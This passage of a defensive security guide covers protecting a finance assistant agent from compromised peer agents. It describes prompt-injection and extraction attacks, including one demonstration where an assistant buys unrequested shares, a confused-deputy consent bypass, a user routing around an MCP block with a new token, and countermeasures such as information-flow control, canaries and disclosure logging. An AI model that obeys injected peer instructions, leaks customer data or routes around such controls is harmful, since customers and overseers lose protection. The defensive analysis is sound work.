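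Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban. Clients could bypass the MCP server's rate limits and monitoring by sending the same token directly to the service behind it. The service's logs could show the wrong program as the source of a request. If an MCP server forwarded tokens without checking them, a thief could also use it as a relay for stolen ones. These rules apply only to servers that use MCP's authorization system, which is optional.

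According to the same page, a server must not accept an MCP handle as proof of identity. It should store the data under both the user's ID and the handle, so that a stolen handle is useless to anyone else.

MCP's November 2025 revision also introduced a way to obtain credentials outside the conversation. The server sends the user to a web page to enter passwords or keys, and must not ask for them in an ordinary form.

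A2A is less strict. A remote agent that needs more access can move the task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`, and the client then has to get the authorisation. A compromised research agent could use this normal protocol step to ask for a credential, for example by claiming that it needs access to the customer's portfolio to tailor the summary.

Under older A2A rules, that credential could become part of the conversation. Red Hat (2025) describes how the client obtained it elsewhere but then passed it to the remote agent in a request body. An earlier A2A specification also had the client send it in a later message. MuleSoft's *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, written for version 0.3.0, checks the message parts for an access token and returns a request for one if it is missing. A token in a message part could easily end up in a log or in the task's history.

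AGNTCY's guide to A2A version 1.0 says sensitive credentials should travel outside the messages. But the companies that use A2A decide each credential's scope, lifetime and revocation. Under the current draft, agents must not treat the change of state alone as permission, or assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task.

The finance assistant's harness, not its model, should therefore handle `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The harness can reject the request if the delegated task doesn't need more access, as with the market summary. If the research agent does need a paid news archive, the harness can obtain a token that works only at the archive and send it by a separate route.

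### Using the agent instead of stealing its token

A compromised peer may be able to get account data without obtaining the token. If the research agent asks which companies matter most to the customer, the assistant's model may call `read_portfolio`. The broker attaches a valid token and signs a correct proof, the account service returns the holdings, and the assistant includes them in its answer. At the account service, the request looks like any other from the assistant.

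A *confused deputy* is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority. In Palo Alto Networks' second demonstration, the financial assistant acted as a confused deputy when it bought unrequested shares. The research assistant never held a credential for the purchase.

Model Context Protocol describes a different confused deputy, an MCP server that connects many clients to an outside service under a single client ID. After a user first consents, the outside service stores a cookie in her browser. An attacker then registers a new client and sends her a link. When she opens it, the service finds the cookie and skips the consent page, and the attacker receives a code to exchange for a token. A peer could put such a link in a finished summary and let the assistant pass it on. The server can prevent this by asking the user to approve each client separately.

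To limit misuse, the company should restrict what the assistant itself can do during a task. The broker can refuse any call to `read_profile` or `place_order` that the market summary task triggers. AGNTCY's software has such rules, which allow or deny a tool by name and can require a person's approval. It checks the rules at every call, so a change takes effect on the next call.

The rules work for tools because an MCP call names the tool. An A2A message has no standard field that names the operation, so the receiving agent has to infer it from free text. AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation and the resources it expects to use. The declaration may only narrow the sender's existing permissions, because otherwise a compromised peer could claim permissions it doesn't have.

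The restriction also has to cover every route to the data. TechRadar reports another case in which an employee's AI assistant couldn't read internal documentation through the company's MCP connection. The employee asked whether a new API token would work, and it did. If the finance company blocks `place_order` only in the MCP connection, a second connection with broader rights may still let the assistant trade.

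The table shows what each protection does against different actions by a compromised peer.

| What the peer tries | Broker attaches the token | Short-lived, narrow token | Key-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the assistant repeat the token | Stops it if no copy reaches the context | No effect | No effect |
| Use a stolen token itself | No effect | Limits the damage | Stops it unless the peer also has the key or a usable proof |
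| Have the assistant place an order | No effect without rules for each task | Stops it if the token can only read | No effect |
| Have the assistant look up another customer | No effect without rules for each task | Stops it if the token covers one customer | No effect |
| Ask for holdings already in the context | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The last row applies to the invented example, where the customer's holdings are already in the session history, so the assistant can send them to the research agent without using any credential.

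## Limiting what a message to a peer can carry

The company therefore has to control what the finance assistant's messages can contain, as well as restrict tokens. The controls below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, and the stronger ones generally leave more of an honest peer's questions unanswered.

Suppose the research agent asks which chip makers matter most to the client and how the assistant will use the summary. With no control in place, the assistant might reply like this (the text is invented):

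> She owns 420 shares in one chip maker and 150 in another, and wants to sell some before she buys a flat this spring. I will use your summary to advise her and then place the order. Orders above 25,000 euros go to the duty desk first, so please mention anything that could move prices this week.

The reply would help an honest research agent write a better summary, but it also discloses the customer's holdings, her plans and part of the `place_order` schema.

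### Instructions and filters

The easiest control to add is a line in the system instructions that forbids disclosure. It is worth including, although in the JustAsk tests a plain line lowered similarity scores by only 6.0% and a detailed one by 18.4%. The line should preferably list what the assistant may send (the topic, the period and the length), because a ban on "confidential" details leaves the model to decide what is confidential. The drawbacks are usually small, but a cautious model may stop delegating altogether, as Claude Sonnet 5 mostly did in Mahapatra's tests when the record was labelled confidential.

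A filter checks each outgoing message before the harness sends it. It works best on exact values, such as an account number or the name `desk_override`. It can also search for the account-service token, as a backup in case the credential broker lets a copy through. In the reply above, it could catch "duty desk" and "25,000", but it would probably miss the mention of the flat.

Adding a language model as a judge catches more paraphrases. Suppose a live filter did as well on each message as the best method in the AgentLeak study (93.4% of leaks caught, 4.8% of harmless passages flagged), and its errors were independent. If a compromised peer drew out eight leaking replies, there would be about a 42% chance that at least one got through (1 − 0.934⁸). The filter would also interrupt about a third of harmless eight-reply exchanges (1 − 0.952⁸).

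An attacker can also rephrase questions until the answers pass. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) argues that a detector has to anticipate every manipulative wording, because the attacker needs only one that it misses. The paper adds that a filter on an assistant's output works in a context that already contains the other agent's messages, which may influence the filter too. The company can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the outgoing message, but the judge then has less information.

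### A reply with fixed fields

The harness can refuse to send free text and accept only a form, which A2A already allows. The restricted reply to the same question would be:

```json
{
  "topic": "semiconductors",
  "region": "worldwide",
  "period_days": 7,
  "length": "short",
  "other_questions": "not answered"
}
```

The model chooses the first four values from fixed lists, and an ordinary program checks them and discards everything else. The harness adds the last line so an honest research agent does not wait for more.

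The customer now gets a more general summary, because the research agent can't find out which companies interest her. Other reasonable questions have the same problem:

| Question from an honest research agent | Why it helps | Result with the form |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies should the summary focus on? | Makes the summary more relevant | Unanswered, because the answer would reveal her holdings |
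| How much does the reader know about the industry? | Sets the right level | Unanswered, unless the company adds a field with "beginner" and "expert" |
| Is she interested in the next month or the next five years? | Decides which news matters | Unanswered; a field for this would hint at her plans |
| Which currency should the prices be in? | Saves conversions | Unanswered, unless the company adds a field |
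| Is there a particular reason for the request? | Prevents misunderstandings | Unanswered; no fixed list can cover the possible reasons |

Each extra field makes the form more useful but also lets more information out. With 40 topics, three regions, four periods and three lengths, the form can be filled in 1,440 ways, so each message carries about 10.5 bits. A ten-digit account number takes about 33 bits, so four messages could carry one. An ordinary clarifying question won't make the model encode the number this way, but an injected instruction might. Limiting the number of replies reduces this risk.

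A field that looks harmless is a more practical danger. If the company added a `companies` field that accepts any listed company, the assistant could fill it with exactly the ones the customer owns. Every value would pass the check, because the form restricts which values the assistant can send but not where it got them.

The best evidence for fixed fields comes from applying them to incoming messages. Abdelnabi and colleagues use a language model to convert the outside agent's messages into fixed fields before the user's assistant receives them. A program then checks every field and replaces free text, such as hotel names, with labels like "hotel_3". Questions about anything outside those fields therefore never reach the assistant. In travel-planning tests with GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempts to extract private information succeeded 20.7% of the time, down from 88.5% without this defense.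 The assistant still covered 95.6% of the required parts of the task, compared with 96.6% before.

### A fresh agent with only the task's data

The harness can also start a new agent for each delegated task and let that agent talk to the peer. For the market summary, the new agent would receive the topic, the period, the length and short system instructions, but no session history or tools. The research agent could question it for eight rounds in free text and learn little more than it needed for the job.

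The main assistant should complete the brief before the peer sends anything, and the harness should check the brief against a form. Otherwise, the main assistant might include the customer's plans in it. The company pays for extra model calls, and the new agent can't answer questions that the brief doesn't cover. If the new agent passes those questions back to the main assistant, the peer is again questioning an agent that has the customer's data.

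Some tasks need only a less detailed version of the user's private data. Abdelnabi and colleagues use a second model to produce this version before the assistant receives the data, so that a home address becomes "the Paris area" and an exact age becomes "adult". The second model never sees the outside agent's messages, so an attacker can't influence it through them. This method lowered the attack success rate with GPT-5 from 88.5% to 29.3% on its own, and to 7.8% when combined with the fixed fields for incoming messages.

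The combination also worked in the insurance and real estate tests, though not always as well. Across all three domains, 10.2% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-5 and 16.8% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models lost little usefulness, but in travel planning Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 86.7% of the required parts of the task, down from 90.5%. Each test used the same model for the assistant and the attacker, so no assistant faced an attacker running on a stronger model.

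The finance company could use the same idea when it delegates calculating portfolio risk. The assistant could send each holding as a percentage of the portfolio, which is enough for many risk measures and does not reveal how rich the customer is. *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) similarly suggests giving a travel agent the user's free dates instead of the whole calendar. It also proposes sending sensitive data, such as payment details, directly from the user to the service provider, so that no agent in between handles it. Anbiaee and colleagues describe these proposals as largely conceptual.

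### Information-flow control

When a single agent has to work with private data and talk to outsiders in the same session, the harness can label each piece of data and check the labels before anything leaves. This is called *information-flow control*. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system of this kind built at Microsoft.

In FIDES, a confidentiality label can list the parties who may read the data. When a model writes something from several inputs, the harness can't tell which of them it used. The output therefore gets only the readers that all the inputs have in common:

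`S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ`

Here `S₁` to `Sₙ` are the sets of readers of the inputs, and `S` is the set of readers of the output. The harness allows a message to recipients `R` only if all of them are in `S` (`R ⊆ S`).

Suppose the customer, the company and the research firm may all read the topic, but only the customer and the company may read the holdings. Only the customer and the company may then read a reply based on both, so the harness blocks it from going to the research firm. The harness checks where the text came from, not its wording, so paraphrasing does not get around this rule.

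A second label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything based partly on untrusted data is untrusted too. The harness can refuse a consequential action, such as a share purchase, if untrusted data influenced the decision. This rule would have stopped the unrequested purchase in Palo Alto Networks' demonstration if the research assistant's messages had been labelled untrusted.

Applied directly, the confidentiality rule would block almost everything. The finance assistant fetched the holdings ten minutes ago, so its whole context now has the narrower label, and the harness would refuse to send even "chip makers, last seven days". This spread of restrictive labels is known as *label creep*. FIDES reduces it by keeping restricted data out of the context. In the invented example, it would work like this:

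1. `read_portfolio` returns the holdings. The harness stores them in a variable and shows the model only its name, `#read_portfolio_0`.
2. The model delegates the market summary. Its context still has the wider label, so the message goes out.
3. The research agent asks which companies matter most. If the model puts `#read_portfolio_0` into its reply, the harness fills in the contents, finds that the research firm may not read them and blocks the message.
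4. The model can instead open the variable with a tool called `inspect`. Its context then takes on the narrower label, and the harness blocks all later messages to the research firm, including a harmless answer about the region.

The model can also use `query_llm`, which gives the variable to a separate model that has no tools. The answer can be limited to a fixed type, such as yes or no. FIDES adds this type to the label, so the company can write a rule that releases a yes-or-no answer but not a paragraph. A peer could still learn a lot by asking enough yes-or-no questions, so the rule also needs to limit the number of questions.

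### What FIDES leaves open

Costa and colleagues assume that the system instructions and tool descriptions are public, and they normally label the user's messages public too. With these defaults, FIDES would protect the holdings but not `desk_override` or the customer's plans for the flat. The company could label this text private, but the text is in the context at every step, so the harness would then block every message the model writes to the research firm. A fresh agent that never receives the text avoids this problem.

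Choosing which parts of a context to label separately is an open challenge, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), because a model processes text from many sources as one stream.

FIDES also doesn't stop a peer from drawing conclusions from the assistant's actions. If the assistant requests a chip-market summary only for customers who own chip shares, the research firm can infer from the request that a customer owns them. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave out such indirect flows because blocking them would make the agent nearly unusable.

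### Security and lost usefulness

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals, which an attacker pursues through text returned by the agent's tools. With GPT-4o and checks switched off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged, and 21 succeeded against FIDES. With checks on, none succeeded against either agent.

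The checks therefore provide the security, and the variables recover some of the lost usefulness. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when not under attack. The last column is the unweighted average of the other four.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
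| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

FIDES completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some of these failures were intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Others happened because GPT-4o confused variable names or made unnecessary calls. Using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model at the time, raised the completion rate for travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

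The zero is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, and a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. The attacks were also planted instructions, not clarifying questions from a peer, and in these tests FIDES created variables only for untrusted data, not for confidential data. For clarifying questions, the case for FIDES therefore rests mainly on its rule, which works only if the data is labelled correctly.

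The loss of usefulness may also be smaller in practice. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that real agents without such checks usually ask a person before consequential actions, while the benchmark lets them act freely. The paper's system, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the model about the labels and rules so it can plan around them. Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human approval, and reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. *APPA* (2026) describes another system, which helps a blocked agent find a permitted way to continue. That system completed 64.2% to 91% of its tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs.

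### Keeping labels when agents pass data on

Labels can also get lost between a company's own agents. CaMeL, a system related to FIDES, uses one model to plan from trusted instructions and another to read untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) connected three agents that each used CaMeL. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. The second included a summary of the details in its request to the third, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions and emailed the details to an outside address.

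The multi-CaMeL defense sends instructions and data separately, and the harness rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL.

In a separate benchmark of professional tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by about 25 percentage points on average, but by only about 14 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, although stronger attacks might have succeeded. The tests show that separate channels stop planted instructions, but they included no confidentiality rules, so they don't show whether separate channels also keep an agent from disclosing too much in its answers.

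A simpler approach is to label whole agents, tools and databases instead of each piece of data. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a *mandatory access control* system, meaning agents can't change its rules. SEAgent tracks the path of tool calls and messages, and applies its rules to allow a step, block it or ask the user. Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded and that SEAgent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent.

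They assume, however, that the tools are trustworthy and that agents exceed their permissions only when hostile input makes them. An assistant that overshares with an honest partner does not fit the second assumption. In the invented example, the coarse labels would also lead to too many interruptions. If the assistant needed the customer's approval for every message to an outside firm after using `read_portfolio`, it would have to interrupt her for every market summary.

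Some rules can be applied without judging what the task requires. *SafeFlow* (2026) has labels for accessing credentials and for sending data outside, and it forbids any path from the first to the second. The finance company could adopt this rule and lose almost nothing, because the harness can supply any credential a peer needs by a separate route.

The company can also limit label creep by changing how it divides work among its agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated thousands of tasks and counted the tool calls that restrictive labels affected. The number fell when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, and when agents connected directly to each other instead of through a central coordinator. But no arrangement eliminated label creep, so they conclude that systems also need a controlled way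 to loosen a label.

### What a signed AgentCard proves

A rule about who may read the data is useful only if the harness knows who will receive it. Before sending the holdings to the risk-calculation firm, the harness has to verify that the receiving agent belongs to that firm.

The firm uses a private key to compute a signature from its AgentCard's contents. The finance company's harness checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must have obtained from a source it trusts. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed the card and that it hasn't changed since.

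A signature doesn't prove that an agent's card is accurate. The firm can sign a card that exaggerates the agent's skills or has an instruction planted in its description.

The signature also doesn't help when an attacker has taken over the real agent. If the attacker changes only the risk agent's system instructions, so that it asks for the customer's name and plans, the card stays the same and its signature is still valid. An attacker who has also stolen the private key can sign a new card.

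A signature on an agent's card covers only the card. Palo Alto Networks writes that verifiable credentials such as signed cards create a tamper-evident record of all interactions, but that would require the agents to sign their messages too. The harness should use a valid signature to identify the recipient, and still send that recipient only what the task needs.

### Approval outside the conversation

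Sometimes a blocked message contains data the task needs. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes releasing such data only through an explicit step that leaves a record. The finance company could ask the customer to approve the release.

Palo Alto Networks recommends asking for the customer's approval through a channel that the model cannot influence. The harness pauses the task and shows the request in a fixed part of the app or as a push notification. It should build the text itself from the recipient's verified name, the data in the message and the original task, for example: "Send your 12 holdings, without your name, to the risk-calculation firm?" If the model wrote the request, a compromised peer might persuade it to call the data "routine details". The harness should save the message while it waits and send exactly the version the customer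 approved.

She is the right person to ask about her holdings, but not about the schema of `place_order`. No peer needs that schema, so the harness should block it without asking anyone.

People approve too readily when they get too many requests. Costa and colleagues warn of this confirmation fatigue, and Louck and colleagues compare it to the way people accept repeated login prompts without looking. If the research agent asked eight questions and each answer needed approval, the customer would have to decide eight times to get one market summary. After several harmless requests, she might not notice that the next one contains her date of birth. She is also likely to agree if refusing means getting no summary, or if she can't tell whether the research agent needs the data.

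Louck and colleagues therefore suggest one approval for a series of related transactions, such as the flight, hotel and taxi for one trip. Kolluri and colleagues let a user approve an email with ten tasks once, instead of approving each action. But they chose not to offer this shortcut for releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

The finance company can combine the two positions. One approval could cover several messages as long as the recipient, the data and the task stay the same, and the harness would prompt the customer again if any of them changed. Market summaries sent in the fixed form would need no approval. The customer would then see few requests and be more likely to read them.

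## What to record and which signs point to extraction

Rules about what a message can carry may contain mistakes, and someone may mislabel data, so the finance company also needs a record that shows when a peer agent has been extracting information. In Palo Alto Networks' first demonstration, the user received an ordinary market briefing, and the visible evidence of the extraction was 17 rows in the financial assistant's activity log.

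### What each record should contain

The harness should write one record for every message it sends to or receives from a peer, including the first request and the finished summary. It should also record every call to an outside tool server, because the call's parameters can carry the same data.

Each record should identify the peer by something the harness has verified, such as a signature or a login, since anyone can copy the name on an AgentCard. It should also include the task, the turn number and the direction of the message, so that an investigator can put the conversation back in order and compare later questions with the original request.

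The data behind a reply is harder to record, because the harness can't tell which parts of the context the model used. But it can record everything in the context and every tool the model called between the question and the reply. A call to `read_profile` during a market summary is suspicious whatever the reply said. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) proves that an auditor who sees only the messages can't in general determine how much private data leaked, so these records are essential.

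Finally, the company should record each use of a credential, both at the broker that attaches it and at the service that accepts it. Each record should contain a *fingerprint* of the credential, a short value computed from it with a secret key. The same credential always gives the same fingerprint, but nobody can recover the credential from it.

Here is an invented record of the assistant's sixth reply to the research agent:

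```json
{
  "time": "2026-10-07T09:14:31Z",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "invoke_agent",
  "gen_ai.conversation.id": "ctx-58",
  "gen_ai.agent.name": "market-research",
  "gen_ai.agent.version": "3.2.0",
  "server.address": "agents.research.example",
  "finance.peer": "research firm, card signature valid",
  "finance.task_id": "summary-1907",
  "finance.task": "chip-market summary, last 7 days",
  "finance.turn": 6,
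  "finance.direction": "sent",
  "finance.context_sources": [
    "system_instructions:v31", "tool_schemas:v12",
    "user_messages", "read_portfolio:call-1"
  ],
  "finance.tools_since_question": [],
  "finance.credential_fingerprint": "a41e",
  "finance.text_ref": "message-store/7c1d",
  "finance.schema_facts_in_reply": [11, 12],
  "finance.schema_facts_in_session": 12
}
```

`finance.text_ref` points to the message text, which is in a separate store. The last two fields, calculated by a method described below, measure how much of the tool schemas the assistant has disclosed.

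### Current OpenTelemetry conventions

Field names beginning with `gen_ai.` and `server.` come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises records of what software does. Its basic unit is the *span*, a record of one operation such as a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to remote agents, with fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the data source and the server's address.

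A company that turns on these spans with their default settings would see that its assistant had exchanged messages with the research agent, but not what the messages contained. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats system instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive, and advises against capturing them by default. Tool parameters and results are also optional. This default protects customers' privacy, but it prevents the company from computing most of the signs described below.

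Many companies also keep only a sample of their spans to save money. The conventions allow for this with a *hook*, the company's own code that receives the full content of each call. Recording software that supports the hook should run it for every call, even when it discards the span. The hook can also change the content before it is stored. The company should also check for length limits, because software may shorten long messages and could cut out the approval rule.

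Some information a security team needs has no standard field. TinyFish's company blog post *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* points out that the agent fields identify which software ran, but not who authorised it to act or within what limits. The conventions also have no agreed fields for A2A tasks. The sample record uses invented field names beginning with `finance.` for this information.

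OpenTelemetry's standard field names may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June, still marked "Development", and had made no official release there by 21 August. The company should keep a table that translates its own field names into OpenTelemetry's, so that a renamed field doesn't silently disable an alarm.

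It should also budget for the work. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), connecting each new agent framework to the conventions takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this while engineers review the plan and the code. Automatic recording doesn't always cover tools that a company's own code runs directly, so these may need separate work.

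### Keeping the log from becoming a second store of secrets

A complete log of the assistant's messages would contain the customer's holdings, her plans for the flat and any token a tool had printed. An attacker who got into the log wouldn't need to question the assistant.

For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content externally and recording only a reference on the span. The two stores can then have different access rules. At the finance company, the engineers responsible for the assistant's speed could see turn numbers and error codes, while only a few investigators could open the text. No agent should be able to read either store.

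The hook should replace every credential with its fingerprint before it saves a message. The secret key used to compute the fingerprint matters most for values that are easy to guess. A century contains only about 36,500 possible dates of birth, so if the fingerprint were a hash without a key, anyone could hash each date and look for a match.

Schemas and system instructions don't belong in each record either. OpenTelemetry's optional `gen_ai.tool.definitions` field holds the complete tool schemas, so a company that enables it would copy `desk_override` into every trace. A version number, such as `tool_schemas:v12`, is enough if the company keeps the old versions somewhere safe.

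The monitoring software needs similar care. El Yagoubi and colleagues gave the language model that judged their test messages only a passage and a disguised scenario number, never the list of protected values. They stored its verdicts without the sensitive text and encrypted the traces. The finance company could run its checks before the hook removes anything, then save the scores for a year and the messages for perhaps a month. A shorter period protects customers better but limits how far back an investigation can go.

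### Secret patterns and canaries

The simplest check searches outgoing text for strings in the format of a token, key or card number. It can also look for the company's actual tokens, without holding a copy of them, by comparing the fingerprint of each token-like string with a list of fingerprints from the credential broker.

Canaries extend this check to data without a fixed format. In production, the company can put a false parameter in a schema, a false customer code in the system instructions and a false token in a configuration file. If one of these appears in a message to a peer, content has leaked from the place where it was planted.

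A false token can also trigger a second alarm at the account service when someone tries to use it. No legitimate program has a reason to present the token, so a single attempt is strong evidence of a leak, even if the token left by a route that nobody was watching. The attempt alone doesn't reveal which agent leaked the token, so each place where a canary is planted needs a different one. If the harness builds a new context for each task, it can insert a different value each time, which also identifies the session.

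The developers should keep canaries out of a real customer's history. A false remark about selling a boat is harmless in a test, but in live operation the assistant might use it when advising the customer. A canary parameter must also have no effect if the model uses it.

As in the disclosure tests, these searches rarely raise false alarms, but they can miss a lot because rewording weakens any check that matches text. A live canary should also look like an ordinary value.

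### Overlap with schemas and system instructions

To find copied text that isn't a secret in itself, the harness can split a protected passage into short runs of words and count how many appear in the outgoing message:

`overlap = runs found in the message / all runs in the protected passage`

The approval rule in the schema of `place_order` reads "Orders above 25,000 EUR need approval from the duty desk", which contains eight three-word sequences. In the earlier invented reply, the assistant wrote that "orders above 25,000 euros go to the duty desk first". This repeats two of the eight sequences ("orders above 25,000" and "the duty desk"), so the overlap is only 25%, although the reader has learned nearly the whole rule.

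The harness has to divide by the length of the protected passage, because dividing by the length of the message would give the same disclosure a lower score in a long reply than in a short one.

This check takes little compute and detects long copied passages well. It also produces false matches, because a phrase like "buy or sell shares" may appear in the schema, in the public AgentCard and in any conversation about investing. The developers can remove such phrases from the list before running the check.

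For something as short as a schema, checking messages against a list of facts works better than looking for matching runs of words. As in the disclosure tests, a language model checks each message against the list, which might include "large orders need approval" and "the limit is 25,000 euros". On live traffic, this requires an extra model call for every message.

### Similarity to the session history

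The customer's history changes with every conversation, so nobody can write a list of facts for it in advance. The harness can compare meanings automatically instead. An *embedding model* turns a sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness between two lists `a` and `b` is the cosine similarity:

`similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)`

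A value near 1 means two sentences are very close in meaning. The harness compares each sentence of the outgoing message with each sentence of the history and keeps the highest value. "She expects to buy a home soon" would probably score high against the customer's remark about the flat, even though few words match.

Legitimate requests also draw on the session history. The customer asked about chip makers, so "summarise the market for chip makers" will be very close to her own question. The harness should therefore compare messages only with the parts of the history that the peer doesn't need. Someone has to decide which parts those are, just as someone has to assign the labels in information-flow control.

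Embeddings are also poor at telling exact values apart. A sentence with her real date of birth and one with a wrong date may score almost the same, so this check should run alongside the searches for exact values.

### Questions that leave the task

The signs so far are in the assistant's own messages, but Palo Alto Networks also recommends checking the peer's messages, a method it calls *context grounding*. When the assistant opens a session, it creates a *task anchor*, a statement of what the user originally wanted. Throughout the session, it checks that the peer's messages stay close in meaning to the anchor. If they depart from it significantly, the assistant flags a possible hijacking and ends the session.

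The harness should write the anchor before the peer's first message arrives, so the peer can't influence it. It should also compare every question with the anchor rather than with the previous question. Otherwise a conversation could move from chip makers to share orders to approval rules in steps that each look small.

The table applies the idea to four questions. The second column is a judgement of how such a check would probably rate them.

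| Question from the research agent | Close to "chip-market summary"? | What a full answer gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Which region should I cover? | Yes | Nothing sensitive |
| Which chip makers matter most to the client? | Yes | Her holdings |
| What will you do with the summary? | Fairly | Her plans, and perhaps the approval rule |
| Which tools can you call, and with what parameters? | No | The tool schemas |

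Context grounding would catch the fourth question and should also catch an instruction to buy shares. It would probably miss the second question, because that question is about the task. The method is therefore more useful for protecting configuration than the customer's data. Palo Alto Networks gives no detection or false-alarm rate for it.

A strict threshold would also interrupt honest peers. For example, a research agent might reasonably ask which currency to use, even though that question departs somewhat from the wording of the original request.

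### Number of turns and direction of flow

Some signs don't depend on the text. The company can count the rounds of questions in its ordinary market-summary tasks and flag any task with more rounds than 99% of them. This would flag about 1% of honest tasks. If honest research agents rarely ask more than two questions, the roughly eight rounds in Palo Alto Networks' first demonstration would stand out.

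However, a count of turns might completely miss the second demonstration, which took only four log rows.

The amount of text sent in each direction can also help reveal extraction. When the finance assistant requests a market summary, it should receive most of the text. Suppose that in an honest exchange the assistant sends a 30-word request, answers two 20-word questions in five words each, and receives a 400-word summary. It has sent 40 of the 480 words, or about 8%. If the peer instead asks eight such questions and gets 60-word answers, the assistant has sent 510 of 1,070 words, or about 48%.

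The harness can take these counts from its own records. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` is a rough substitute. The "tokens" in that name are pieces of text that a model reads or writes, not access tokens.

Inside a company's system, where data goes can be a stronger sign of extraction than how much is sent. In the attack Naik and colleagues tested, the user's question needed only the database agent and the central agent, but the email agent also sent a message to an outside address. If the log lists which agents each kind of task normally involves, a program can flag the email step without reading the message.

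These counts are limited because a flow can be normal in every respect except its content. If an agent added one sentence about the flat when answering a reasonable question, none of the counts would change enough to notice.

### A token used from a new place

A stolen token leaves evidence when the thief uses it. The account service records the fingerprint, the network address and, for a token bound to a key, the key that signed the request. A program then checks each use against the places where that token should appear.

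Checking the address a token is used from is unreliable for human users, because people travel and change phones. It works better for the finance assistant's token, which only the credential broker should present. Use from any address other than the broker's is suspicious, and so is a request to a service the token wasn't issued for. False alarms will come mainly from the company's own changes, such as its cloud provider moving the broker to another machine, so whoever moves the broker should update the list of expected addresses.

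This check works no matter how the token leaked, but only after the theft. If the token lasts five minutes, the thief may have finished before anyone reads the alarm. The check also can't detect a confused deputy, because those requests come from the broker as usual.

### Adding up small disclosures

Suppose the developers have listed 25 facts that a stranger could learn from the assistant's tool schemas. Harmless messages sometimes match a fact or two by accident, so the developers block only replies that contain more than 10% of the list. The research agent then asks twelve questions, and each answer gives away two new facts. No reply is blocked, but the agent learns 24 of the 25 facts.

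Each reply contains two of the 25 facts on the list, or 8%, which is below the limit, so it correctly passes the check. After twelve replies, the research agent has 24 of the facts, or 96%.

The harness therefore needs a running total. After each reply it adds the newly disclosed facts to a set and divides the size of the set by the length of the list:

`Dₜ = |F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ … ∪ Fₜ| / N`

`F₁` to `Fₜ` are the sets of facts in the replies so far, and `N` is 25. The formula uses the union of the sets so that a repeated fact counts once. If the harness added the percentages instead, an assistant that mentioned the same harmless fact in every reply would eventually trigger an alarm.

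Here is the result with an additional limit of 25% for the whole session:

| Reply | Facts in this reply | Running total | Passes the 10% limit per reply? | Passes the 25% limit per session? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8% | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | 24% | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 2 | 32% | Yes | No |
| 12 | 2 | 96% | Yes | No |

If the harness checks each reply before sending it, it stops the fourth one, and the research agent has learned 24%.

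A limit per session isn't enough, because the research agent gets a new session with the next market summary and can collect another 24% there. Four sessions with three replies each would again give it 96%. The company should also keep a total for each peer across all sessions. It should group peers by the firm that operates them, as far as it can verify this, because one firm may run several agents.

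This total should not reset at the end of the month, because the research firm still has what it learned. The total can reset when the company changes the schema. Facts about customers need a separate total for each customer, with a much stricter limit, because even a single date of birth is a serious loss. One token should exceed any limit.

The totals can be stored as lists of fact numbers, as in the sample record, so they add little risk if somebody steals the log.

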